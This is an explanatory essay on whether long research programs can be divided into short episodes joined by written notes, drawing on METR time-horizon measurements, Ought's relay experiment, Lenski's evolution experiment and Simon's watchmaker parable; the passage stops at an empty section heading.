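# Do Long Research Programs Need One Continuous Thinker, or Can They Be Split into Short Episodes?

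## What does it mean to split a research program into short episodes?

A research program is a line of scientific work on connected questions that lasts a year or more. Some programs occupy one person or group for decades. The daily work consists of much smaller tasks, such as fixing a script, trying a lemma, or repeating a measurement that looked odd. On one view, long research consists of these tasks, joined by notebooks, data and drafts. On the opposing view, the tasks make sense only to someone who has worked on the problem for a long time, and much of what that person understands is never written down.

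The disagreement now matters in practice because an AI language model can take into account only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. It loses anything outside that window unless a person or the model has written it down somewhere the model can look. If long research can be split into short episodes connected by written records, a model that works well for a day or a week could carry out projects that last years. Otherwise, the model would need something closer to a memory that grows over months.

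An episode is one stretch of work by one worker, human or AI, that ends in a stop or a handover. At a handover, a worker without the predecessor's memories takes over from the written state, meaning the notes, code, data, drafts and plans the predecessor left behind. Onboarding time is the working time the newcomer spends reading up on the project before making any useful progress.

### Order, pause and replacement

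People who call a piece of work inherently long may mean that its steps must come in a fixed order, that it cannot be stopped and restarted, or that nobody else could take it over. Work can easily have one of these properties without another. An astronomer following a fading supernova cannot pause for a month, because it would keep fading, but observers can change shifts every night. A mathematician halfway through a proof can go on holiday for a month and lose little, but a colleague might not be able to finish the proof from the notes in that time.

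A fixed order looks like an obstacle to splitting, and by itself it is not one. The clearest demonstration is a thought experiment in Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, a review of ways to build good answers to hard questions out of many small human contributions. Ought imagines a worker H who has 15 minutes. The simplest way to get more than 15 minutes of thought is to call H repeatedly, which Ought calls iteration. A chain of three workers, each producing an answer a, runs as follows:

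`a₁ = H(x, 2, blank)`, then `a₂ = H(x, 1, a₁)`, then `a₃ = H(x, 0, a₂)`

Here x is the task, the number is how many calls remain, and the last item is the partial answer so far. The first worker sees the task and an empty starting point, and leaves a partial answer, a₁. The second worker improves on it, and the third finishes. Each worker has to wait for the previous one to stop, so the work is fully sequential, but three different people can still do it. A chain of 8,000 calls would hold 2,000 hours of thought, about a working year, and no worker would spend more than 15 minutes on the problem.

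The result might still not be good. Ought requires that workers be able to read and write the notes in the time they have. In a fifteen-minute episode, a worker who spends fourteen minutes reading notes has only one minute to improve on them. It partly helps to let workers follow references and open only the parts they need, because the full record can then be far larger than what any one of them reads, but someone still has to know which parts to open.

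In iteration, each worker takes the project as it stands and advances it a little, without needing a plan of the whole. This is closer to how a scientist works from one day to the next than the more familiar method of dividing a problem into parts, which Ought calls recursion. To compute 351 × 5019 by recursion, a worker can give 300 × 5019 to one helper and 50 × 5019 to another, then have the results added to a last 5019. The helpers can work at the same time, but someone must first see how to divide the problem, which is often the hard part in research.

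That comparison also shows that long research doesn't need unbroken thought. Researchers sleep, teach, fall ill and work on other things, and a biologist who comes back to the bench after a weekend has ended one episode and begun another. The biologist's advantage over a replacement on Monday is memory. Some of it duplicates the notebook, but some was never written down, such as the hunch that a certain reagent is unreliable or the three explanations considered and dropped on Thursday.

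Ought runs into the same gap when workers may overwrite a shared document. A single person who had made all the edits would remember every earlier version, while each worker in the chain sees only the latest one. So the dispute over long research is about whether it needs lasting memory or can rely on a written record, and we can't settle it by showing that the work has a fixed order or can be interrupted. For a language model, being paused and being replaced are nearly the same, because an instance that resumes with an empty context window is like a newcomer with the same training as its predecessor.

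### What a time horizon measures

The usual way to put a number on how long a task an AI can handle comes from METR, an organization that tests the capabilities of AI systems. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, had skilled professionals attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and timed the ones who succeeded. They then ran AI agents on the same tasks and fitted a curve for each agent:

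p(success) = σ(β · (log h − log t))

In this formula, t is the typical time successful humans took on the task, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The slope β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the probability is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that the agent has a 50% chance of completing. For o3, an OpenAI model from early 2025, h was about 110 minutes. Horizons at 80% reliability were four to six times shorter. With a curve that steep, an agent has roughly a one-in-eight chance of completing a task ten times as long as its 50% horizon.

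METR's page of current figures, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, describes a time horizon as a measure of task difficulty, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the AI works for two hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Horizons also vary by type of work. METR (2026) puts those for visual computer use 40 to 100 times lower than those for software and research tasks, partly because the models' vision is poor.

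The measure also does not extend to work nearly as long as a research program. In May 2026 METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), which projects the trend to workweeks and workyears, excludes models above 16 hours from its fits. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), three quarters of the tasks for which METR has real human timings take less than 1.3 hours, even after excluding a set that takes under a minute each. A time horizon of a month is therefore an extrapolation from much shorter tasks.

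A more basic problem with using time horizons to settle the dispute about memory is that they are measured against people new to a project, so they leave out the accumulated understanding whose value is in question. METR designs its tasks to be self-contained, so that a person with no history on the project can do them, and advises reading a two-hour task as what a new hire could do in two hours. When Kwa and colleagues looked at repairs to METR's own code, they found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. The AI agents' success rates fitted the contractors' times and were worse than the maintainers' times would have predicted. Skill may explain some of the gap between contractors and maintainers, but familiarity with the code plausibly explains much of it.

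METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could do them in parallel. Its example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes new faults that make sense only to somebody who knows what has already been tried. People couldn't split this work up and do it in parallel, but they might be able to take turns, with a good log telling each person what has been tried.

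*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) defines a task as long-horizon when its outcome depends on retaining state, keeping track of dependencies or recovering from errors across repeated interactions. The number of steps is a poor guide to this. In one of the paper's examples, an agent took 98 actions, but only two changed anything outside the agent. It renamed an account and sent a message to the wrong person. The paper also distinguishes the length a task requires from the length of an actual run, because repeated failures can stretch twenty operations to eighty. Similarly, a discovery that took people eleven years may not have needed that long, although in research it is seldom clear, even afterwards, which dead ends were avoidable.

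### The tag-team test and the decomposed horizon

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, proposed a test for whether people can tag-team a long task. Suppose Alice has been working on the task, and her employer could at any moment replace her with Bob, a smart generalist with no connection to the project. If Bob could carry on smoothly after a short talk with Alice or a brief look at her notes and products, the task passes. Byrnes expects AI models to manage such tasks. He doubts that these tasks are enough for AI to transform the world, because he thinks demanding projects accumulate interconnected ideas that a newcomer cannot absorb quickly.

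The test is strict in ways that matter for research. It allows a replacement at any moment, even in the middle of a derivation, whereas real handovers usually happen at chosen points, such as after a draft or a finished data set. It also allows very little onboarding. Bob's general education matters less than it may seem, because Byrnes's worry concerns knowledge peculiar to the project, which no textbook or website contains. A Bob with a doctorate in the field would have the same difficulty to a lesser degree.

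Alice also has to decide what to write down before she knows what Bob will need. A task may be easy to hand over in hindsight, when the few facts that mattered are known, but in the middle of it, Alice doesn't yet know which facts those are. Choosing what to record may therefore require the understanding of the project that the notes were supposed to make unnecessary.

For projects that a newcomer could take over after a week of reading, a number is more useful than a yes-or-no test, and one came out of an exchange about AI and software. In April 2026, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* that AI agents had completed software engineering jobs that would take people months to years. A commenter questioned whether these jobs were really that long. Suppose the job is to rewrite an existing program, with a set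 of tests to show whether the copy behaves like the original. A newcomer can pick one failing test, look up how the original behaves, repair the copy and check that nothing else broke. One person can move the project forward in a few days and then hand it to somebody else.

The commenter therefore asked how short each person's stay could be if any number of people could work on the task and it still had to get done. For the rewriting job, the answer might be a few days, even if one person working alone would need a year. In that case, an AI that completes the job has matched a large crew of short-stay workers, but it has not shown that it can do what a person with a year's experience of the project can do. The commenter added that such a crew would make a lot of mistakes in whatever the tests did not cover and would leave code that is hard to maintain.

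Greenblatt broadly agreed and defined the idea more precisely. An AI has a decomposed horizon of one week on a task if it has a 50% chance of matching a team whose members each work for one week before being replaced. The team's total labor is capped at about 100 times what the task would normally take. The cap is needed because an unlimited supply of people could solve some problems by trying everything. A project that would take one person 2,000 hours may use up to 200,000, or 5,000 stints of 40 hours. This generous cap limits labor but not calendar time. If the stints had to follow one another, they would take people 96 years.

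A one-week horizon can now mean two different things. In METR's sense, the AI succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person a week. In the decomposed sense, the AI may also manage work that would take a person a year, provided a team could do it with each member working for only a week. Greenblatt thought an AI with the second kind of horizon could greatly speed up AI research, but was unsure how much a team can accomplish when it must split the work heavily but has far more labor available. Greenblatt also judged models already far better than people at taking in a complicated situation, as long as somebody has written it down reasonably clearly, so a series of AI instances might succeed at handing work along where a series of people would fail.

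A project can do badly on Byrnes's test and still have a modest decomposed length. If a newcomer needs three weeks of reading before contributing anything, nobody can swap workers at will, but stints of two or three months may work well.

### A thirty-year experiment made of single days

Richard Lenski's long-term evolution experiment with the bacterium *E. coli* can be split into short episodes about as well as any program in biology. Lenski started it in February 1988 at the University of California, Irvine, with twelve populations descended from nearly identical cells. Every day somebody moves one hundredth of each culture into a flask of fresh medium. The cells multiply a hundredfold by the next day, which takes between six and seven doublings. Every 500 generations, or about 75 days, the laboratory freezes a sample of each population, and the frozen cells can grow again.

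The steps must happen in order, since generation 30,000 has to descend from the one before it. But the work can pause, because the populations can be stored in the freezer. Lenski's group stopped and restarted them when it moved to Michigan State University in the early 1990s, and again during the pandemic in 2020. The workers can also change. Students and technicians have come and gone for decades, and in 2022, after some 75,000 generations, the populations moved to Jeffrey Barrick's laboratory at the University of Texas at Austin, which has continued the transfers.

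The daily routine easily passes the tag-team test. A competent newcomer can learn it from a written protocol, and Lenski built in safeguards against mistakes. Half of the populations carry a genetic marker that changes the color of their colonies on a test plate, so alternating marked and unmarked flasks makes many mix-ups visible. After a mistake, the laboratory can go back to an earlier culture. The frozen samples serve as the written state here, and in one respect they are better than notes, because nobody had to guess in 1988 what later workers would want to know. Biologists have since read whole genomes from cells frozen long before such sequencing was affordable.

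Deciding which experiments to run on those samples is a different kind of work. Around generation 31,500, one population evolved the ability to feed on citrate in the presence of oxygen, which *E. coli* normally cannot do. The ability could have come from a rare mutation that might have occurred at any time, or it could have depended on earlier changes. To find out, Zachary Blount, who had joined the laboratory as a graduate student, restarted the population from frozen samples taken at many earlier points and let it evolve again. The ability reappeared only in cells from about generation 20,000 or later, which suggested that it depended on earlier changes.

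Blount could do this with samples that other people had frozen before he arrived, which counts in favor of splitting. But he worked in Lenski's laboratory, with Lenski as an adviser and co-author, and Barrick had also worked there before taking over the experiment. For 34 years, everyone who chose the experiment's questions could consult Lenski, who knew its whole history. Nobody has tested whether a capable outsider with the frozen samples, the protocols and the published papers, but no access to that group, would choose an equally good next question.

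## Do any research tasks take years in themselves?

The transfers in Lenski's experiment span decades, but each one takes only part of a day. Several AI researchers think nearly all long work is like this. In their view, a project takes years because it contains many tasks, none of which requires a worker to stay for years.

*Clarifying and predicting AGI* (Ngo, 2023) builds a scale for artificial general intelligence (AGI) on this idea. Ngo calls a system a t-AGI if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t. A one-hour AGI would beat them at taking exams and writing short articles, a one-day AGI at running scientific experiments or reviewing papers, and a one-month AGI at supervising large projects and making new discoveries. The scale more or less stops at one year, because a one-year AGI would beat people at basically everything. Ngo acknowledged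 that some projects, such as the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, take far longer, but thought they "can almost always be decomposed into subtasks that don't require full global context". He added that the full context often helps people anyway.

Ngo presented this as an intuition and gave no example of such a division. One reader objected that gaining expertise takes longer than a year, citing learning higher mathematics from scratch and training as a surgeon. But those years are spent training the worker, and a language model starts a project already knowing most of what is in the textbooks. The objection is stronger for the new knowledge that research programs exist to produce, which no textbook contains yet.

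Byrnes, who proposed the tag-team test, gave an example of such knowledge in the same discussion. He once worked on the early design of an unusual lidar, a device that measures distance with laser light. After puzzling over it for a month or two, he had a set of concepts specific to that device. If somebody suggested a weaker laser, he could immediately list what would get better, what would get worse and how to compensate. He doubted that a language model could ever do this kind of work. Ngo answered that a month of original lidar research is a one-month task, so on his scale it already requires a one-month AGI. They disagreed about how hard that month would be for an AI. Since Byrnes built his understanding in a month or two, the example is good evidence against splitting such work into single days, but it doesn't support the idea that a worker must stay for years.

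### Why longer tasks can be easier to divide

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, developed the idea further in March 2026 in Planned Obsolescence, a publication about the future of AI. She began with a task that takes an hour, such as finding out why one software test fails. Giving the error message to one person, the print statement to another and the faulty line to a third would not be sensible, because each action depends on everything the programmer has just seen. One person has to keep all of it in mind.

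Her eight-hour task is writing a simple browser game. The game has recognizable components, but they affect one another. The programmer working on the rules discovers that they depend on how the game draws its graphics, and handling the player's input means changing the main loop. Several people could share the work, but one person making a hundred small decisions in a day would probably finish sooner.

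Dividing the work starts to help once a project takes a month. A team building an online shop can write a design document that explains how the pieces fit together, then give the checkout to one person and the inventory page to another. Even someone working alone may want a written task list to keep track of what remains. Projects that take several person-years nearly always have milestones and a team. Cotra concluded that human work seems to get easier to divide as it gets longer, and that very few tasks take a year in the way that fixing a simple bug takes an hour. Most large software projects looked to her like "a bunch of few-week tasks in a trenchcoat". She named one possible exception, a mathematician who struggles with a hard conjecture for a year before the breakthrough.

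If this is entirely right, an AI needs to work well for only a few weeks at a time. Cotra imagined agents that can consistently do 80-hour tasks. Some would spend their work week deciding how to divide the project's current goal, others would carry out the pieces, and all would keep records good enough that no agent had to understand the whole project. Such a group could keep making progress on a project of any size. She did not expect this to work fully, but thought it might work for a surprisingly large class of software projects.

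All of her worked examples come from software, and most are about people working at the same time. When people can work on separate parts simultaneously, each evidently needs little of what the others know, so her long projects are evidence that work can be split. The short tasks that are hard to share are weaker evidence against splitting, because a second programmer could still take over the hour-long bug halfway through with a few lines of notes.

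### Team time and solo time

A METR colleague whom Cotra calls Tom proposed measuring a task's difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need, rather than the time one person would need. On an arithmetic test with 100 questions that take 30 seconds each, one pupil would need 50 minutes, but 100 pupils answering one question each would finish in 30 seconds. Fixing the failing software test takes about an hour by either measure, because extra people cannot help much.

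Cotra noted that the two measures had given nearly the same results on METR's tasks so far because those tasks took between one second and perhaps 20 hours. The measures should diverge on longer work. If a one-month team project contains ten person-years of labor, an AI that moves from two-week to one-month team tasks may appear to jump by years in solo time. The trend in solo time would then steepen even if the AI's underlying ability kept growing at the same rate.

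Team time has its own problem, because it includes time spent waiting. No team of any size could have bred Lenski's 75,000 generations of bacteria in much less than 31 years, so the transfers would count as a 31-year task in team time, although no worker has to stay for more than a day. The decomposed horizon handles this case better because it measures how long each worker in a succession must stay.

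Team time can also understate how long a task takes. Suppose a team finishes a job in a month because an engineer who has known the system for six years told everyone which parts they could safely change separately. The one-month figure doesn't include those six years, which may be what made it possible to divide the work.

Both measures also depend on how much help a worker gets. Most human tasks that last months involve collaboration, as METR pointed out in January 2026, but METR's own tasks do not. An AI with a three-year time horizon might be able to replace someone who gets the usual feedback from a manager, or it might be able to do the whole job alone, and we can't tell which from METR's data. A scientist's three-year project usually involves an adviser and colleagues who remember parts of it, so even in human research one person seldom keeps the whole project in mind.

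### The two watchmakers

Herbert Simon, who studied organizations and human problem-solving, had worked out decades earlier how much work can be saved by dividing a task well. *The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) describes two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have 1,000 parts each. Customers keep telephoning. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer, it falls apart and he has to start again. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch, so when he answers the telephone he loses only the unit he is working on.

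Let p be the probability that the phone rings while the watchmaker adds a part, and let Eₖ be the expected number of steps, including wasted ones, that it takes to put k parts together in a row. The watchmaker must first reach k − 1 parts and then take one more step. With probability p, that step fails and he needs another Eₖ steps from the beginning:

`Eₖ = Eₖ₋₁ + 1 + p · Eₖ`

Starting from E₀ = 0, this gives for n parts in a row:

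`Eₙ = ((1 − p)^−n − 1) / p`

With n = 1,000 and p = 0.01, Tempus needs about 2.3 million steps per watch. Hora has to complete 111 units of ten pieces each: a hundred small units, ten larger ones and the watch itself. Each unit takes about 10.6 steps, so a watch takes roughly 1,200. The table also includes a watchmaker who builds ten units of a hundred parts and then joins them.

| How the watchmaker works | No calls | Phone rings in 0.1% of steps | Phone rings in 1% of steps |
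|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 parts in one run | 1,000 | 1,720 | 2,316,000 |
| Ten units of 100, then joined | 1,010 | 1,062 | 1,743 |
| Units of ten throughout | 1,110 | 1,116 | 1,174 |

By this calculation, Tempus takes about 2,000 times as long as Hora when the phone rings in 1% of steps. Simon got about 4,000 by combining three rougher ratios. Hora must complete 111 times as many assemblies, Tempus loses 20 times as much work per interruption (100 parts against 5), and Tempus needs about 20,000 times as many attempts per completed assembly. The 5 is too low because it counts only the work Hora loses when the phone rings. Nine out of ten of his attempts succeed, and those use all ten parts, so his average attempt takes about 9.6 steps. Using 9.6 instead of 5 roughly halves Simon's estimate.

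The units don't have to be small. Units of a hundred parts take about 50% more steps than units of ten, but they still save more than 99.9% of Tempus's work. If the phone rings in only one step in a thousand, or about once per watch, Tempus needs only 54% more steps than Hora. If it rings less than about once in 5,000 steps, Tempus is faster, because Hora needs 110 extra steps to join the units. In research, a phone call corresponds to a handover, and a stable unit to a result that the next worker can use without knowing how the previous one got it, such as a proved lemma. Dividing the work helps a great deal if workers change often compared with the length of the job, but it may not justify the paperwork if they rarely change.

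Real handovers usually do less damage than the phone calls that interrupt Tempus, because a half-finished analysis remains usable after its author leaves. Hora also has a complete design before he starts. Simon's other example is closer to research because the worker has to find the answer. A safe has ten dials with a hundred settings each. A thief who tries combinations blindly would on average have to try half of the 10²⁰ possibilities. If each dial clicks faintly at its correct setting, the thief can set the dials one at a time and needs about 500 tries. Simon thought signs of progress shorten the search for a proof in the same way. The clicks also make it possible to split the work, since without them a thief who had set three dials couldn't tell a successor whether those three were right.

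He also used the watchmakers to explain why so many things in nature consist of parts within parts: among possible complex forms, these were the ones that had time to evolve. Something similar may happen to projects. People change jobs and retire, so a project that collapses whenever somebody leaves is unlikely to be finished, and most finished projects will be divisible. This may partly explain why Cotra finds that large projects nearly always break into milestones. But some problems may have stayed open for decades because nobody has found a way to divide them.

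### When the parts affect each other

Few real projects divide as cleanly as Hora's watch. Simon called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions between its parts are weak compared with those inside each part. He pictured a building with well-insulated rooms, each split into cubicles by thin partitions. If the cubicles are heated unevenly, the temperature within each room evens out in a few hours, but the rooms still differ from one another. After several days the whole building has evened out. Each room behaves almost independently in the short run, and in the long run the other rooms affect it only through their average temperatures.

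The heat flows can be written as a table with a row and a column for every cubicle. Simon calls a system nearly decomposable if all the large numbers lie in blocks along the diagonal, one block per room, and every number outside the blocks is below some small number ε. Very few conceivable systems meet this condition, and fewer still meet it for a smaller ε, but Simon thought that such systems are common in nature and society. In a research project, a chemist who needs the boiling point of a new compound can use a colleague's measurement and its error without knowing anything about the afternoon in the laboratory, just as one thermometer reading is enough to describe a room.

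The division fails when a change in one part helps only if another part changes too. *The Structure of Problem-Solving Knowledge and the Structure of Organisations* (Marengo, Dosi and colleagues, 2000) gives the example of an aircraft, which a more powerful engine may make worse unless the wings also change. Suppose the present design scores 5, the new engine alone lowers it to 4, new wings alone lower it to 3, and both together raise it to 8. If one team tests only the engine and another tests only the wings, both will reject their changes, and the company will keep the design that scores 5. Better communication about test results would not help, since both teams' tests are accurate.

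In the model, a design with 20 features and two options for each has 1,048,576 possible combinations, and searching all of them is certain to find the best one. Settling one feature at a time takes at most 40 steps, but the search may get stuck at a design that no single change improves. If two groups search ten features each, they cover 2,048 designs in total, but they are certain to find the best one only if no feature in one group affects a feature in the other. Marengo and colleagues conclude that people with limited time must divide a problem where the connections matter least, and accept that they may miss the best answer.

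In return they get a good answer sooner. Brusoni, Marengo and colleagues (2007) found in a similar model that dividing a problem more finely speeds up the search but usually leaves it stuck at a worse solution. Dividing too finely was an advantage when the problem was complex but stayed the same. When the problem kept changing quickly, searching by separate parts was inefficient in the long run. They note that this is the opposite of the usual advice.

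These models use simplified rules to describe firms searching for designs, so their numbers do not apply to laboratories. The trade-off they describe does seem to matter for research, but in different ways for different kinds of research. A team that wants a better battery can be happy with the second-best design, but a mathematician who has proved nine of the ten lemmas a proof needs does not have a proof, and if the tenth is false, the other nine may be useless.

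### Finding the division can be the hard part

Once someone has divided a task well, its length alone is not much of an obstacle, even for unreliable workers. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) demonstrated this on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a stack of disks is moved between pegs. The 20-disk version takes 1,048,575 moves. A model that gets 99.9% of moves right would have less than one chance in 10⁴⁵⁰ of getting them all right. The researchers had separate model calls vote on each move, and the system finished without an error. Most moves needed only a few votes. But the puzzle has a known procedure, so nobody had to discover which steps lead to the solution.

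A reader raised this difficulty in reply to Ngo's claim about long projects, writing that finding the right decomposition is often the hard part in mathematics. The reader thought that an AI that reasoned like an average mathematics undergraduate at enormous speed might match a year of a mathematician's work, but doubted that it would match fifty years. Before a proof exists, nobody knows which lemmas to prove, and a useful lemma often looks no different from a useless one until much later, so mathematicians often lack early feedback like the clicks of Simon's safe. The published proof hides this difficulty because a reader can check its lemmas one by one, which makes it look as if a team of students could have shared the work.

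Economic theory offers a stronger version of the objection. Marengo and Dosi (2005), in *Division of Labor, Organizational Coordination and Market Mechanisms in Collective Problem-Solving*, showed that when the parts of a problem depend on each other in complex ways, separate decision-makers are unlikely ever to produce the best solution. They add that finding the best division of a problem is harder than solving the problem itself. If so, planning the perfect division before handing out the pieces can never save work. But a research group doesn't need the best division. It can start with a mediocre one and correct it as it learns more. The model also fixes the smallest pieces in advance, whereas a scientist who receives one piece of a project can divide it further.

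Most tests of AI agents leave out the work of deciding what to do. David Rein, a METR researcher, said in AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast episode on time horizons, that METR's tasks tell the agent what to do, while much of the challenge in the real world is figuring that out. He mentioned a colleague who, for reasons like this, would call hardly any of METR's tasks messy. Success on an 80-hour task with clear instructions is therefore weak evidence that an agent could have written those instructions.

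In another online discussion, one commenter argued that being able to do every part of a task doesn't mean knowing what the parts are. Someone replied that managers break projects into parts all the time and do it fairly quickly, so an AI that can do other tasks of that length should be able to learn this one. That is a fair reply if the manager has seen many similar projects, but it is less convincing if the project is the first of its kind. The manager's short planning session may also draw on years of experience with the people and the product.

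When workers pass the work along without any plan, as in Ought's chain of fifteen-minute workers, nobody has to divide it up, but each worker still has to choose what to write down before knowing what will matter. In *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks* (Second Thoughts, late 2025), Steve Newman, a software engineer who helped create what became Google Docs, described how that choice can go wrong. When he finishes a small piece of a large project, he also gains a slightly better understanding of the problem, or a small hint that something is off. Twenty such hints may eventually make him rethink the whole approach. If twenty different workers had received one hint each, each would have had good reason to leave it out of the notes.

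Newman compared two of his own projects. Three people built the first version of Google Docs in four months, about one person-year of work, and could easily keep the whole system in their heads. His later company, Scalyr, spent ten years and roughly 100 person-years on a system for analyzing the logs of web applications. Its senior engineers had to look at a month of separate faults and find one change that would prevent a whole category of them. The founders also spent months deciding on a new direction after losing their largest customer midway through. Newman concluded that skill at one-year projects does not carry over to larger ones. His account is also an example of dozens of people sharing 100 person-years of work. But he was there throughout, as Lenski was, so we can't tell from it how the company would have done without anyone who remembered the early years.

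Some research may never take long enough for this to matter. A reader who works on language models told Second Thoughts that the average research project in that field takes three or four months, and even major ones rarely take more than nine. In his experience, the well-known exceptions, such as the development of GPT-4, were easy to divide. If he is right, an AI that could work for four months could complete most single projects, although someone would still have to choose the next one.

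Cotra conceded much of the objection. People on large projects benefit from a sense of the bigger picture that their task lists don't capture. She guessed that dividing a six-month project precisely enough for people without this sense to carry it out might itself take two months. If planning always took a third of the project's length, a three-year project would need a year of planning, and no fixed limit on an AI's working time would be enough for every project. The planning might also be divisible. At the same ratio, one person could spend four months dividing the year of planning, and another could spend about six weeks dividing those four months. This only helps if someone can divide the planning without already understanding the project, which is doubtful in the cases where the objection is strongest.

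The one-third figure is a guess about a single imagined project, and nobody has measured how planning time grows with the length of research. Cotra also expected that AI agents, being cheaper and more patient than people, could write far more documentation than any human team would tolerate, including many of the small hints that a person would not bother to record.

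## How much is lost when someone new takes over the work?

Ought also ran a version of its thought experiment, the chain of fifteen-minute workers, with real people. From September to November 2018, 103 volunteer programmers worked on problems in relay. The first player had ten minutes to work on a problem, writing notes in a shared document and code in a shared editor. Then a second player, who had seen none of this work, took over the document and editor for ten minutes, and so on until someone computed the right answer.

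The problems came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that require some insight and a working program. One of the simpler ones is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. One player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes for a typical problem, and Ought expected the relay to be much slower.

### Ten minutes each

The players started 40 problems, worked for 48 hours in total and solved four. On the solved problems, the relay took between about 1.1 and 2.3 times as long as the estimate for one person. That range leaves out every problem on which the relay failed, so it understates the time lost to handovers. The count of four out of 40, however, overstates the loss. The 48 hours were split into 288 ten-minute turns, or about seven per problem, and 15 of the problems never had more than five players. Someone working alone might not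 have solved those in 50 minutes either.

Some chains went much better than others:

| Problem | Turns | Time at ten minutes per turn | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prize Strings | 3 | 30 minutes | Solved |
| Empty Chairs | 7 | 1 hour 10 minutes | Unsolved, but with significant progress |
| A Scoop of Blancmange | 13 | 2 hours 10 minutes | Answer off by 0.00000001 |
| Pandigital Step Numbers | 41 | 6 hours 50 minutes | Unsolved |

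In many turns, players spent most of their time reading. One player remembered opening ten-page documents that listed everything earlier players had tried but gave no clear next step. A few times, the player spent the full ten minutes reading the problem and the attempts so far, with no time left even to rephrase the problem for the next person.

In Pandigital Step Numbers, the players had to count the numbers below a certain size that contain every digit and whose neighboring digits differ by one. Their program tracked which digits a number already contained, but one line failed to mark the first digit as used. That mistake was still there when the 41st player stopped. To find it, a player had to understand both the problem and the code, which was hard in ten minutes. The website showed only whether the final answer was right. Someone working alone could easily have made the same mistake,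 but would have had hours to look for it in a familiar program.

Players made the most progress when their predecessor had left them a small job that they could do without understanding the whole problem. On one problem about prime numbers, for example, the job left in the notes was to write a fast test for whether a number is prime, which a programmer can do in ten minutes without knowing what the test is for. Players also began to label their notes and cross out dead ends so that later players could see what to skip. Some spent their whole turn tidying the document and listing next steps, which added nothing to the solution itself but could save time for everyone who came later. In at least one document, the players made this an explicit strategy.

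The experiment provides little evidence about longer turns. If the notes take ten minutes to read, they use up a whole ten-minute turn but only 0.4% of a 40-hour week. A week of work would also produce longer notes, but probably not 240 times longer. Most of the volunteers played only a few times, and they might have improved at handovers with practice. Ought did not run a rigorous comparison with people working alone, and the project's leader later said it was unclear whether the problems, the teams or the software had caused the poor results.

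The player who described the ten-page documents also said that the relay felt a lot like returning to their own work after a break. If they hadn't left themselves good notes on what to do next, they had to spend time working out what they had already done. So part of the loss measured in the relay may come from stopping and restarting, which a single researcher also has to do.

### Contractors and maintainers

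In METR's comparison of outside contractors with the people who maintain its code, the source of the 5 to 18 times gap mentioned earlier, each contractor worked on one job from start to finish. Kwa and colleagues took five recent requests for changes to METR's own analysis code, one of which turned out to contain two separate jobs. They recorded how long the maintainers needed and then gave the requests to contractors. Maintainers graded the results as they would a colleague's work. Code scored 1 if they could accept it as it stood, 0.75 if it had trivial flaws, 0.25 if it needed minor changes first, and 0 if it needed a fundamental rewrite.

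Only four of the six jobs have times for both groups:

| Job | Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio | Extra time | Contractor's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a plot that failed to save | 5 min | 81 min | 16 | 76 min | 1 |
| Change a statistical calculation | 20 min | 113 min | 5.7 | 93 min | 0.25 |
| One half of the double request (slightly altered) | 5 min | 69 min | 14 | 64 min | 1 |
| Add comments to ten files | 5 min | 93 min | 19 | 88 min | 0.75 |

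The ratios differ by more than a factor of three, but the extra time is always between 64 and 93 minutes. The contractor needed hardly more extra time for the job that took a maintainer 20 minutes than for the five-minute jobs. We would expect this if newcomers spend about 80 minutes getting oriented and then work at nearly the maintainers' speed. If the same were true of longer jobs, a newcomer would need only 17% more time for a job that takes a maintainer eight hours, and 3% more for one that takes 40 hours.

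Four jobs are far too few to establish this, and the contractor who spent 113 minutes had not quite finished. The longest job, which took a maintainer nearly four hours, would have been the best test, but it has no contractor time.

A second small comparison by Kwa and colleagues fits the same pattern. SWE-bench Verified is a set of real repairs to open-source software, with estimates of how long each would take an engineer who had already spent a few hours learning the code. METR gave six of these repairs to its contractors. The four with estimates of less than 15 minutes took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. The two with estimates of one to four hours took between two and three hours, so on those the contractors were about as fast as the engineer assumed in the estimates.

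The contractors also lacked some knowledge that wasn't specific to METR. They had to look up general tools and methods used in the code, such as bootstrapping, which estimates the uncertainty of a result by repeatedly drawing random samples from the data. The AI models that METR tried on the same jobs, all from 2024, knew these tools and methods but had trouble with the larger context of the code. In about 30 attempts, they never fully completed the job that the maintainers found easiest, which was adding comments to ten files.

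Apart from its title, the request for the statistical change consisted of one sentence, "Currently the hierarchical bootstrapping does not reweight runs." A maintainer knows which calculation this refers to, what the weights are for and where to change them. A contractor new to the work has to find this out, although the maintainer could have written most of it down in a few minutes. Kwa and colleagues mention other advantages that are harder to put in a request. Maintainers can guess the cause of a fault from similar past faults, and they know when their organization would prefer a quick patch to a thorough repair.

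Newcomers were also worse at judging other people's work. METR's contractors took an average of 8 minutes to grade each attempt at the code, compared with 3.5 minutes for maintainers. Two maintainers' grades for the same work correlated at around 0.9, while contractors' grades correlated at only 0.5 to 0.6. In a long succession of workers, everyone has to decide which predecessors' results to trust, so poor judgment might do more damage than slow work.

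### How onboarding time grows

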